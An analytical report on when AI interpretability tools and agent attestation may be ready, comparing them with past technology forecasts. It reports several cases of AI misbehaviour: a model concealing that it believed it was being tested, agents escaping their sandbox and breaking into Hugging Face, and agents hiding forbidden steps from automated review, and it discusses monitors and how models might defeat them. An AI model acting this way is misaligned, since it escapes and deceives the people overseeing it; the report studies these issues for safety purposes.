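Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the field's best-known dates in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). The essay describes a "brain scan" for AI models that would be very likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable version within five to ten years (by 2030–2035). The essay also gives Anthropic's own goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

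The two dates are for similar achievements but are at least two years apart, probably because the bet is a forecast and the 2027 date is a target. A company can reasonably set a target it will probably miss, so quoting 2027 as Amodei's prediction overstates the essay's confidence. Gülen's headline overstates the target itself, because detecting most problems in a model is much less than decoding it.

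Amodei could point to recent results. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers had learned to use sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each match one recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. The company had also begun to trace circuits, the chains in which one feature triggers another. When a user asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggered "Texas", which together with "capital" triggered "Austin".

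Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found would be at most 3% of them. Researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand and expected to find millions. The most direct evidence for the 2027 goal was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and a single planted flaw can't show what share of natural ones the tools would catch.

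Three months before the essay, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what the field could not yet do. Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey co-wrote it, and both their teams have since changed direction.

The 2027 deadline has not passed yet, and the goal's wording will make it hard to score. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. Scoring "most model problems" requires a list of a model's problems, and nobody has one for a real model.

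Anthropic has set other goals that are much easier to check. In February 2026 it undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had "moderate confidence" in this goal and completed it on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic graded the result itself and set the goal less than a year ahead, but unlike the interpretability goal, this one included a comparison that the method could have failed.

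### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and that it would measure progress with empirical tests. The team had already reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the team also thought most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models that act as agents and reason at length.

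A year later, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main aim of Anthropic's team had been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The post was published on 3 December, so that window runs from June 2027 to June 2028.

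These changes are evidence against the idea that researchers were close to understanding models completely. Their effect on the 2027 goal is less clear, because someone can detect a problem without understanding the whole model. Moving people from full explanation to detection could make that goal more likely to be met. Anthropic also made the change partly because demand for interpretability tools was rising. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more.

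The most promising new tools turn activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, $V$, learns to describe an activation $h$ in words. The other, $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

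$$h \;\xrightarrow{\;V\;}\; \text{description} \;\xrightarrow{\;R\;}\; \hat{h}$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. If $R$ can rebuild the activation from the description alone, the description must contain much of the activation's information. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a phrase could help $R$ while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested, and they checked their case studies with independent methods.

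They used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes an earlier example involving Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often. Behavioural tests alone had made it look safer than it was, and interpretability can correct this kind of error in a release decision.

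Tools that translate activations into text now help run production monitors at Anthropic, months after the paper on them appeared in May 2026. That is a fast start compared with the aircraft technologies in NASA's records. But Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

There is less sign of such use elsewhere. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's long reports on the incident and found no mention of interpretability. Investigators may have tried the tools without writing about it, but they would probably have mentioned a method they routinely relied on. Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, has put a lot of work into investigating incidents involving the company's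 own models.

### A readiness level for each use

The levels below are judgements based on this evidence, not ratings by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any agency. Level 6 means a demonstration in a relevant environment, and level 7 means a prototype working in the real setting. Monitoring has two rows because it must be much more reliable as a main safeguard than as a backup.

| Use | Level | Range for careful raters | Evidence that counts most |
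|---|---|---|---|
| Research aid | 8 | 6 to 9 | Researchers use the tools and confirm leads by other methods |
| Supporting evidence for release | 7 | 5 to 8 | Audits of real Claude models before release |
| Monitor in production, as a backup | 7 | 6 to 9 | Monitors already run at Anthropic |
| Monitor in production, as the main safeguard | 5 | 4 to 6 | Anthropic's own view that the tools are not reliable enough |
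| Assurance of no dangerous aims | 3 | 2 to 4 | Success in finding planted flaws |

Raters could disagree about the research aid's maturity because the tools are still changing quickly. In 2026 Anthropic's team introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had published a better version in *Circuits Updates*. The original averages measurements from many positions in the text, some of them very noisy, while the new one sorts the positions into groups and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code but asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. A strict rater would want a finished version first, while a lenient one would expect a research instrument to change and would count this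 one as already working where scientists need it.

For release decisions, the disagreement is about what counts as a relevant environment. Opus 4.6 was a real model awaiting release, which would support a level of 7 or even 8. But the published audit findings are case studies of successes, which do not show how many leads were false. The describing tool also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so each new model needs its own version, which someone has to test in the short time before release. A rater who gave weight to these points could reasonably assign a 5.

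The backup monitor's level depends on how literally a rater reads the scale. Level 9 is for technologies that have worked in actual operation. The monitor is already in use, but whether it has worked depends on what it catches, what it misses and how many false alarms people have to read. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood", so a cautious rater would give the monitor a 6 until error rates from live use are available.

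The ratings for assurance differ, perhaps because raters disagree about what the experiments have demonstrated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI agents on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool beat those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. A lenient rater would call this a laboratory demonstration and choose level 4. A strict rater would choose level 2, because the agents showed that they could find a problem, while assurance means showing that there isn't one, which nobody has done even on a small model.

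Nanda goes further and doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. But Nanda thinks interpretability would be worth the investment if it helped with the systems that come before superintelligence, and that depends on the first four rows of the table, not the last.

Anthropic's 2027 goal, to "reliably detect most model problems", is closest to the row for a main safeguard because it describes something people could rely on. Most of the evidence in every row comes from the people who built the tools, and people in that position gave generous ratings in weapon programmes. An outside team could narrow the ranges by planting flaws in some models and asking Anthropic's researchers to identify them without knowing how many had flaws. The hits, misses and false alarms would give a release committee the error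 rates it lacks, and would be a fairer test of the 2027 goal than anything in its wording.

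## When could agent attestation be ready to deploy?

Agent attestation deals with plainer facts than interpretability does, such as which company is running an agent. Parts of it are mature because engineers have signed messages and checked machines for decades. Vendors already sell agent attestation, but it is unfinished, and some parts exist only as competing drafts.

### What a hotel could check

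Suppose an AI agent asks a hotel's website for a room. Before taking the booking, the hotel could ask for four kinds of evidence:

1. Which company operates the agent. The operator signs the request with a key that only it holds.
2. On whose authority the agent acts. The customer's account provider issues a short-lived credential, for example one that lets this agent spend up to €300 on a room before Friday.
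3. What software is running. The processor in the operator's data centre signs a report on the programme and model it has loaded.
4. What the agent did. Each service that the agent uses adds an entry to a record that an outsider can check later.

Few businesses need all of this. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Knowing which software sent a request also does very little to help the service decide whether to allow it. But if the agent goes over the customer's budget, working out who pays requires knowing both the limit the customer set and what the agent did.

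### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. For a message $m$,

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, \sigma) = \text{true or false}$$

The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that message. An ordinary API key, the string of characters that a programme presents to use a service, is weaker. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that such keys do not prove identity, since anyone who obtains one can use it.

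Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, proposed Web Bot Auth as a way to sign automated web requests. Rijo (2026) describes the steps in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. The operator publishes its public key at a fixed address on its own domain. Its agent then adds three fields to each request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and a pointer to the key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature to confirm which domain is responsible for the request.

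The signature must cover the website's domain name, but the page address and message body are optional. Someone who copied a signature covering only the domain name could reuse it for other pages on the same site until it expired. Cloudflare does not check for reuse, so it suggests an expiry of about a minute. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only delete the matching public key and wait for each website to refresh its copy.

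The signature also does not identify the customer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the protocol. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, lists authenticating the end user as out of scope.

### What trusted hardware adds

An agent can hold perfectly valid credentials while it runs a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes. Remote attestation is meant to catch this. It relies on the processor's protected area, or trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) sets out the procedure for a programme $f$ that receives input $x$ and returns response $r$:

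1. The processor loads $f$ into the protected area and computes a measurement $m$ of it. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the programme changes.
2. The programme runs, and the system computes a second fingerprint, $d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$, which ties the report to this particular exchange.
3. The hardware signs $m$ and $d$ with a protected key whose certificate leads back to the platform's provider, such as Intel or Amazon.
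4. The hotel checks the signature and compares $m$ with the measurement of a version it already trusts.

The hotel now has to trust the provider and know which measurement to expect. It also depends on the operator to install the latest fixes, because researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections in trusted hardware.

An attestation report covers only what the hardware measured. In the guardrail design, the hardware measures a wrapper programme containing a safety filter, and the developer loads the agent afterwards. A valid report therefore shows that a known filter ran on the response, but shows nothing about the agent behind the filter. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that turns the model's own internal activity into a signal that a specific model produced a specific output.

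Even a complete measurement only identifies a version; it doesn't show that the version is safe. Someone has to test that version, and a model that passed can still misbehave after reading a malicious web page. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had carried faultless attestation, Hugging Face would have known whose agents they were, but the attestation would not have prevented the break-in.

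### Where each part stood at the end of 2026

Signed requests are the part of agent attestation furthest along in everyday use. Cloudflare put them into production in July 2025, less than seven weeks after publishing the proposal. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for hosting agents both sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls its implementation experimental, and tells websites to keep using network addresses as the default check. Visa and Mastercard built payment schemes on the same foundation, and Rijo reports that this led to the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

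The readiness of proof of authority depends heavily on the setting. Inside one company, NIST points to standards that already cover much of what is needed. OAuth 2.0 lets a user authorise one application to act in another without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. However, NIST says people commonly give agents their own passwords. For consumers, it describes work on tying an agent's credentials to its user as "still in early phases". *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits NIST's planned demonstration project to agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

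Engineers also disagree about whether agents need new protocols. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft with authors from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the login company Okta, applies existing standards and defines no new ones. Others want new protocols, and *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) identifies two independent proposals, both called AAuth.

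Websites want to know more about the customer. In *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Cloudflare complains that servers see only the intermediary. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), sites can now use a hashed user ID, a scrambled code for the account, to act against a single account behind a shared agent. This helps a site block one abusive customer without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. But Flanagan worries that identifiers exchanged to establish trust in agents could let companies link a person's activities across many services.

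Attested computing itself is an ordinary commercial product. Intel has sold processors with protected areas since 2015, and Nvidia later added similar protection to the graphics processors that run most large models. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists finished IETF documents on the architecture (2023) and the format of the signed token (2025). The formats for reporting check results were still drafts in May 2026.

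Attesting a whole agent takes more work. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a research system that measures the agent's code, its models and the user's inputs, and also attests the graphics processor. To save time, Omega remeasures only the components that have changed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) covers a longer chain, from identity to accountability, but only in simulation. When a request first arrives, before the agent runs, the software compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with approved versions. It does not check them again, and it does not measure the machine the agent runs on.

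The record of actions is the least mature part. Companies keep their own logs, but these are of little use to outsiders who suspect the companies of changing them. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues lists what an audit log must contain but defines no signed record of the decision to allow an action, according to another draft, the IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026). In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on tracing what agents do across services. The IETF declined the request in July but held such a session in November.

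A record can also be authentic without identifying anyone who is accountable. In the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), one participant observes that an agent's credentials expire with its session and do not name a lasting owner. Checking whether the recorded actions were acceptable is a further step. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes testing an agent's observed actions against limits derived from its authorised job. The design is for shared scientific computers, where the administrators know what each job is supposed to do, whereas a hotel dealing with a stranger's agent does not have that information.

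The levels below are judgements of the same kind as the ones for interpretability.

| What someone would rely on | Level | Range for careful raters | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which service sent a web request | 8 | 7 to 9 | In production, but the standard is unfinished |
| An agent's authority inside one company | 7 | 6 to 9 | Established standards, poor everyday practice |
| An agent's authority between strangers | 5 | 3 to 7 | Payment pilots, competing proposals |
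| Which programme a protected processor runs | 9 | 8 to 9 | Sold and used commercially |
| Which complete agent is running | 5 | 4 to 6 | Research systems |
| A record of actions that an outsider can check | 3 | 2 to 4 | Draft designs |
| The whole chain between organisations | 3 | 2 to 4 | Simulation only |

A rater who counts the Dutch card payment as a prototype in its real setting could give authority between strangers a 7. A rater who thinks of an agent booking hotels, doctors and flights for a customer none of the providers knows would choose 3 or 4. The six parts average just over 6, but the whole chain gets a 3 because it is rated at the level of its weakest part.

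### Dates from standards bodies and analysts

Web Bot Auth has the clearest schedule. On 23 October 2025, the IETF gave the new working group until the end of April 2026 to submit its main specifications for approval, and until the end of August for a guide to running the system. According to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the group adopted its first draft of the protocol on 1 September 2026. The finished version had been due four months earlier.

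The lack of an approved standard is poor evidence that the technology was late, because Cloudflare and others had been running it for over a year. A forecast that treated the standard's due date as the date of first use would have been about ten months too late.

Other schedules are looser. In July 2026, the editors of a draft on credentials for running programmes hoped to finish it before the IETF's November meeting, according to IETF notes. NIST published its concept paper in February and received more than 600 responses, but the demonstration project was still listed as "planned" in the notice for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which writes login standards, told NIST that the identity systems agents depend on are "still maturing". None of these sources gives a year for agents in general.

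Forecasts of trusted hardware do give years, but for computing as a whole. The Japanese panel, for example, gave 2028 and 2031. In October 2025, Gartner predicted that by 2029 trusted hardware would protect more than three-quarters of the operations run on untrusted infrastructure. That prediction will be hard to verify, because few people outside the cloud companies could count the operations. Neither forecast is much help in estimating when a hotel could check an agent, because that also requires the other three kinds of evidence.

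A show of hands at the July session on agent communication serves as a crude survey. Participants voted 154 to 51 to form a working group, but 124 to 38 against its initial scope. While 137 said they would write or review drafts, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. These people had chosen to attend, so their enthusiasm for writing standards is not surprising. The number willing to implement the protocols matters more for estimating when products will appear.

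### How long earlier trust standards waited

Several earlier standards also had to persuade one organisation to sign something and another to check it.

| Standard | Published | Wide use | What drove adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed domain names (DNSSEC) | 1997, reworked 2005 | Still partial | A publicised flaw, a government order, discounts |
| Caller authentication for telephones | 2006, replaced 2018 | 2021, in the US | A law with a deadline |
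| Provenance labels for media (C2PA) | 2022 | Still partial | Agreements among companies, new laws |

DNSSEC lets the owner of a domain name sign its address records, so an attacker cannot quietly send visitors to a different machine. Owners gain little from signing until visitors' internet providers check the signatures, and providers gain little from checking until owners sign. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how easily an attacker could forge unsigned records, and the US government ordered its agencies to sign their domains by the end of 2009. Most missed the deadline. Roughly a third of internet users now rely on servers that check signatures, but only about one in twenty .com names is signed. More than half of Dutch names are, because the Dutch registry gave sellers a discount on signed names.

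Telephone companies had a similar problem with callers who fake their numbers. In 2006 the IETF published a way to sign a caller's identity, but hardly anyone used it. It published a replacement in 2018, Congress passed a law against illegal robocalls in December 2019, and the regulator required large US carriers to sign and check calls on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021. Wide use came about three years after the replacement and fifteen years after the first version.

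A better design also helped. Equipment along the route often altered the messages and broke the signatures in the 2006 version, and the 2018 version fixed much of that. But carriers had little reason to pay for either version until the law required it, so the deadline probably explains most of the speed of adoption.

Signing phone calls did not end robocalls. A signature shows that a carrier vouches for the number, and a fraudster can obtain a real number. Many calls also lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment. A chain of AI agents has the same weakness. If a task passes through four organisations, each with an independent 80% chance of supporting a shared record of actions, the complete record survives only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$).

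C2PA labels are signed notes attached to a picture or video that describe its origin and edits. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded the group behind them in 2021, and some cameras, phones and image generators now add the labels. Viewers often don't see them because many sites strip them from uploaded files. A California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms to keep and show such information from 2027, which will be another test of how a legal requirement affects adoption.

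Signed agent requests spread faster than any of these, because Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and could start checking signatures for all of them at once. Agent traffic also passes through a small number of AI companies, so decisions by a few of them can get most requests signed. Records of actions can't spread this way, because every service an agent uses must contribute to them. A legal duty could make those services take part, but it would meet opposition. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defends automated access to public information as a central value of the open internet.

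Attestation is ready to deploy now for two uses. A website can use a signature to identify which company's service sent a request, as long as that company signs its requests. A company can also control its own agents with existing standards if it stops sharing passwords with them. Two large firms that already trust each other, such as a bank and a card network, could plausibly run the whole attestation chain between them by about 2029, because they need nobody else's agreement.

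Between strangers, the record of actions will probably determine when attestation is ready. The group that wrote the 2018 caller standard formed in 2013. The IETF was still holding a preliminary session on agent records in November 2026, so if the work again takes about five years, a standard would arrive around 2031. Wide use would follow in about 2034 if there were a deadline like the one for telephone companies, and perhaps not at all otherwise.

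## Do track records from other technologies apply to AI safety techniques?

The estimate that strangers' agents might share records of their actions by about 2034 takes its timescale from a standard for telephone calls. Any date borrowed in this way rests on an argument:

1. Experts who placed earlier technologies on timelines erred in known ways. They missed dates by many years even for technologies that did arrive, overlooked the one slow step that most technologies had, and kept postponing the hardest problems.
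2. AI safety techniques resemble those technologies in whatever caused the errors.
3. Placements of AI safety techniques will therefore err in similar ways.

There is fairly good evidence that experts misdated other technologies, although the errors ran in both directions. It is easier to deny that AI safety techniques resemble those technologies. The Comanche helicopter was late, but it isn't obvious why that should matter to someone building a tool to interpret language models. For the track record to apply, though, AI safety techniques only need to share whatever made the earlier dates wrong.

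### Models keep changing

Aircraft wings work in the same air every year, but AI safety techniques have to work on models that developers replace every few months. DARPA's heat maps became outdated when chatbots arrived, and the tool that describes activations in words needs a new version for each Claude model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the most important capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

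The older forecasts include a few technologies whose targets also keep changing. According to Yokoo, the 1992 Japanese panel expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, and graders later blamed technical difficulty for its absence. HIV mutates so quickly that immunity to one strain often fails to protect against another, and there is still no licensed vaccine. Influenza also changes, but the World Health Organization recommends strains twice a year, and manufacturers put them into a familiar product. For interpretability, the equivalent would be a routine for rebuilding and testing a tool on each new model in the weeks before release. Researchers will probably develop that routine well after their first successful tool, so a date forecast for the tool is too early for the routine.

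Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that training methods that reduced bad behaviour in small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but the methods may not work on a new generation of models, which may be trained differently or reason without writing their steps down.

### Someone may be trying to defeat the technique

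Computer security has the longest record of techniques that opponents try to defeat. In 2001 the PaX project released a defence for Linux that places the parts of a running programme at random positions in memory, so that attackers can't know where to find them. Microsoft built the same idea into Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007. Attackers then found ways to make programmes reveal the positions. The defence still makes attacks harder, but engineers don't rely on it alone.

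A security tool's readiness can therefore fall even if the tool doesn't change. The older studies rarely measured this. GAO scored weapon programmes on cost and schedule, and Kott and Perconti gave credit for a military technology that existed by 2020, even if an enemy could defeat it. Their results may help estimate when a safety technique will first work, but not so much how long it will keep working.

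Both AI techniques face opponents. Attackers break trusted hardware, and a model might learn to defeat interpretability tools that read its activations. Nobody has good data on how quickly a model could learn to do this, and such learning is probably the most important way the second premise could fail.

### Who wants it

A technique that works can still go unused until there is demand for it, as happened with some medical tests. In the early 1960s the American microbiologist Robert Guthrie devised a cheap blood test for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages a baby's brain unless the baby gets a special diet. Massachusetts made the test compulsory in 1963, and most American states had screening laws by the middle of the decade. George Papanicolaou first reported in 1928 that cells from the cervix could reveal cancer, but the smear test came into wide use only in the 1950s and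 1960s. Demand doesn't explain the whole difference, since Guthrie's test was also simpler than a smear, which needs a trained person to read it.

Legal pressure had a similar effect on signed telephone calls. Agent attestation is in the same position, because the company that pays to produce the evidence is usually not the one that benefits from checking it. Interpretability depends less on outside buyers because AI companies build the tools and use them on their own models. This probably helps explain how quickly Anthropic started using its activation-reading tools.

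### Software moves faster, with an exception

There is some evidence that aircraft and railways are a bad guide to software. Yokoo reports that in the Japanese surveys, a high share of topics in computing and communications were fully realised, unlike in transport and energy. Even some computing topics that respondents had rated as unimportant came true. The 1971 panel expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and the idea became an ordinary part of the internet. The technology that matured fastest in NASA's data on readiness levels was also software, for managing airport traffic.

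Companies can write and distribute software quickly because they don't have to build factories or lay track. That speed helped signed web requests, but it helps much less when the task is to show that something is absent, such as errors in a programme or dangerous aims in a model. The forecast of large programmes without errors, for example, failed.

### Familiar weaknesses

Hardly anyone who predicts when an AI safety technique will be ready defines "ready", and few of these forecasters have had their past predictions scored. Both problems make the predictions less reliable, but neither is unique to AI safety. The topics in the Japanese surveys were often just as vague, and the respondents' past predictions hadn't been scored either. These similarities are reasons to expect the same kinds of errors in AI safety forecasts.

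AI safety specialists are also still estimating timelines for their own field. The transport researchers found that experts did worst on technologies between the laboratory and wide use. Several of the most important safety techniques are at that stage, including activation monitors that companies might use as their main safeguard.

Fitting a technique into a working product still takes effort. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. Probes that did well on short texts in earlier tests often failed on the much longer inputs from product users, so the researchers had to design new ones. The Comanche's engineers had a similar problem when they tried to run its avionics modules together. The second premise looks sound in this respect.

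### Does AI speed up research on safety techniques?

If AI now does much of the research, timescales from past technologies could be far too long. The evidence for this is better for AI capabilities research than for safety research, and even for capabilities it is disputed.

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of AI's role in its research within about two months. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on that model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Decrypt reported that month that the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build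 its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The accounts may conflict, perhaps because things changed in a few weeks or because people emphasize different things in an interview about faster releases than in a safety report. They could also both be true. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a lab might need a great deal of help from AI just to keep its usual pace. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it compares progress with a trend, while the chief's remark includes no number.

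There is stronger evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the case.

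Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes partly from more computing power, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling the overall pace requires research methods to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the speed of that improvement, $s$, grows with the square root of labour, $L$:

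$$s = L^{1/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = s^2$$

That gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times, which Cotra raises to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because earlier in the year METR (2026) criticised a survey of model use in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and framing, and pointed to earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

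These figures are about capabilities. Safety researchers at the same company can use the same models, so they may gain a similar amount of labour. But if new models also arrive twice as fast, some of that extra labour goes into updating techniques, and a team that works twice as fast may get no closer to a technique that works on the latest model.

For safety research specifically, Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one kind of bad behaviour at a time, such as deception or flattery, and asked them to train it out of a small model. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing methods and building on each other's results. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

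$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten kinds of bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. For all seven behaviours that the people covered, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, taking about six hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

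The comparison favours the agents in two ways, and the researchers acknowledge both. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of research. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average.

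The task also suited automation because public benchmarks could already measure whether a fix worked. Chen and colleagues contrast it with problems such as uncovering information a model has but does not reveal, where a flawed result can fool the people checking it. Detecting hidden aims is a problem of this second kind. Even with clear benchmarks, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, including some in which agents hid a forbidden step from the automated review. An agent doing interpretability research would have more room to fool its supervisors.

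*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related difficulty with a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. At each step, the agents and researchers estimate the probability that the new model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. The plan also requires that the first agent isn't scheming, but people would need another source of assurance for that, and no interpretability tool can yet provide it.

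AI has helped with interpretability in a narrower way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite the best programs found so far, to search for probe designs that keep working on unfamiliar text. It also used AlphaEvolve to find prompts that attack the probes.

How much any of this shortens the wait depends on what the wait consists of. If a technique needs $R$ years of research and $W$ years of everything else, such as trials in live use, and AI makes the research $k$ times faster, the total is

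$$T = \frac{R}{k} + W$$

If a technique needs one year of research and two years of trials, a fivefold speed-up in research cuts the total from three years to 2.2. Interpretability has more research left, so AI could bring it to maturity considerably sooner. Attestation between organisations mostly needs agreement on standards and companies willing to adopt them, and faster research does little for either.

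Specialists who study the speed-up also underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The closest comparisons

Estimating a base rate for a safety technique requires choosing which older techniques to count. The techniques in the table all detect or prevent hidden faults, as interpretability tools are meant to do.

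| Technique | First result | Routine use | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smear test for cervical cancer | 1928 | 1950s to 1960s, United States | 25 to 40 years |
| Blood test for phenylketonuria | Early 1960s | Mid-1960s, most US states | 4 years |
| Proving that a programme cannot crash in certain ways | 1977 | 2003, Airbus | 26 years |
| Fuzz testing, which feeds a programme random input | 1988 | Mid-2000s, Microsoft | 16 years |
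| Random memory positions | 2001 | 2007, Windows | 6 years |

These dates depend on what counts as routine. Google began a free fuzz-testing service for open-source software in 2016, and using that date would lengthen the wait to 28 years. All five techniques succeeded, so the table doesn't show how many similar ones failed.

Security tools are the closest match for monitors. They face opponents who adapt, software companies can install them without asking anyone else, and they are useful even when imperfect. The six and 16 years in the table are how long security tools took to reach ordinary use by a large company. Anthropic's monitors reached that stage in months, as a backup. No security tool in the table became a safeguard that engineers would trust alone, so a monitor may take longer than six or 16 years to fill that role.

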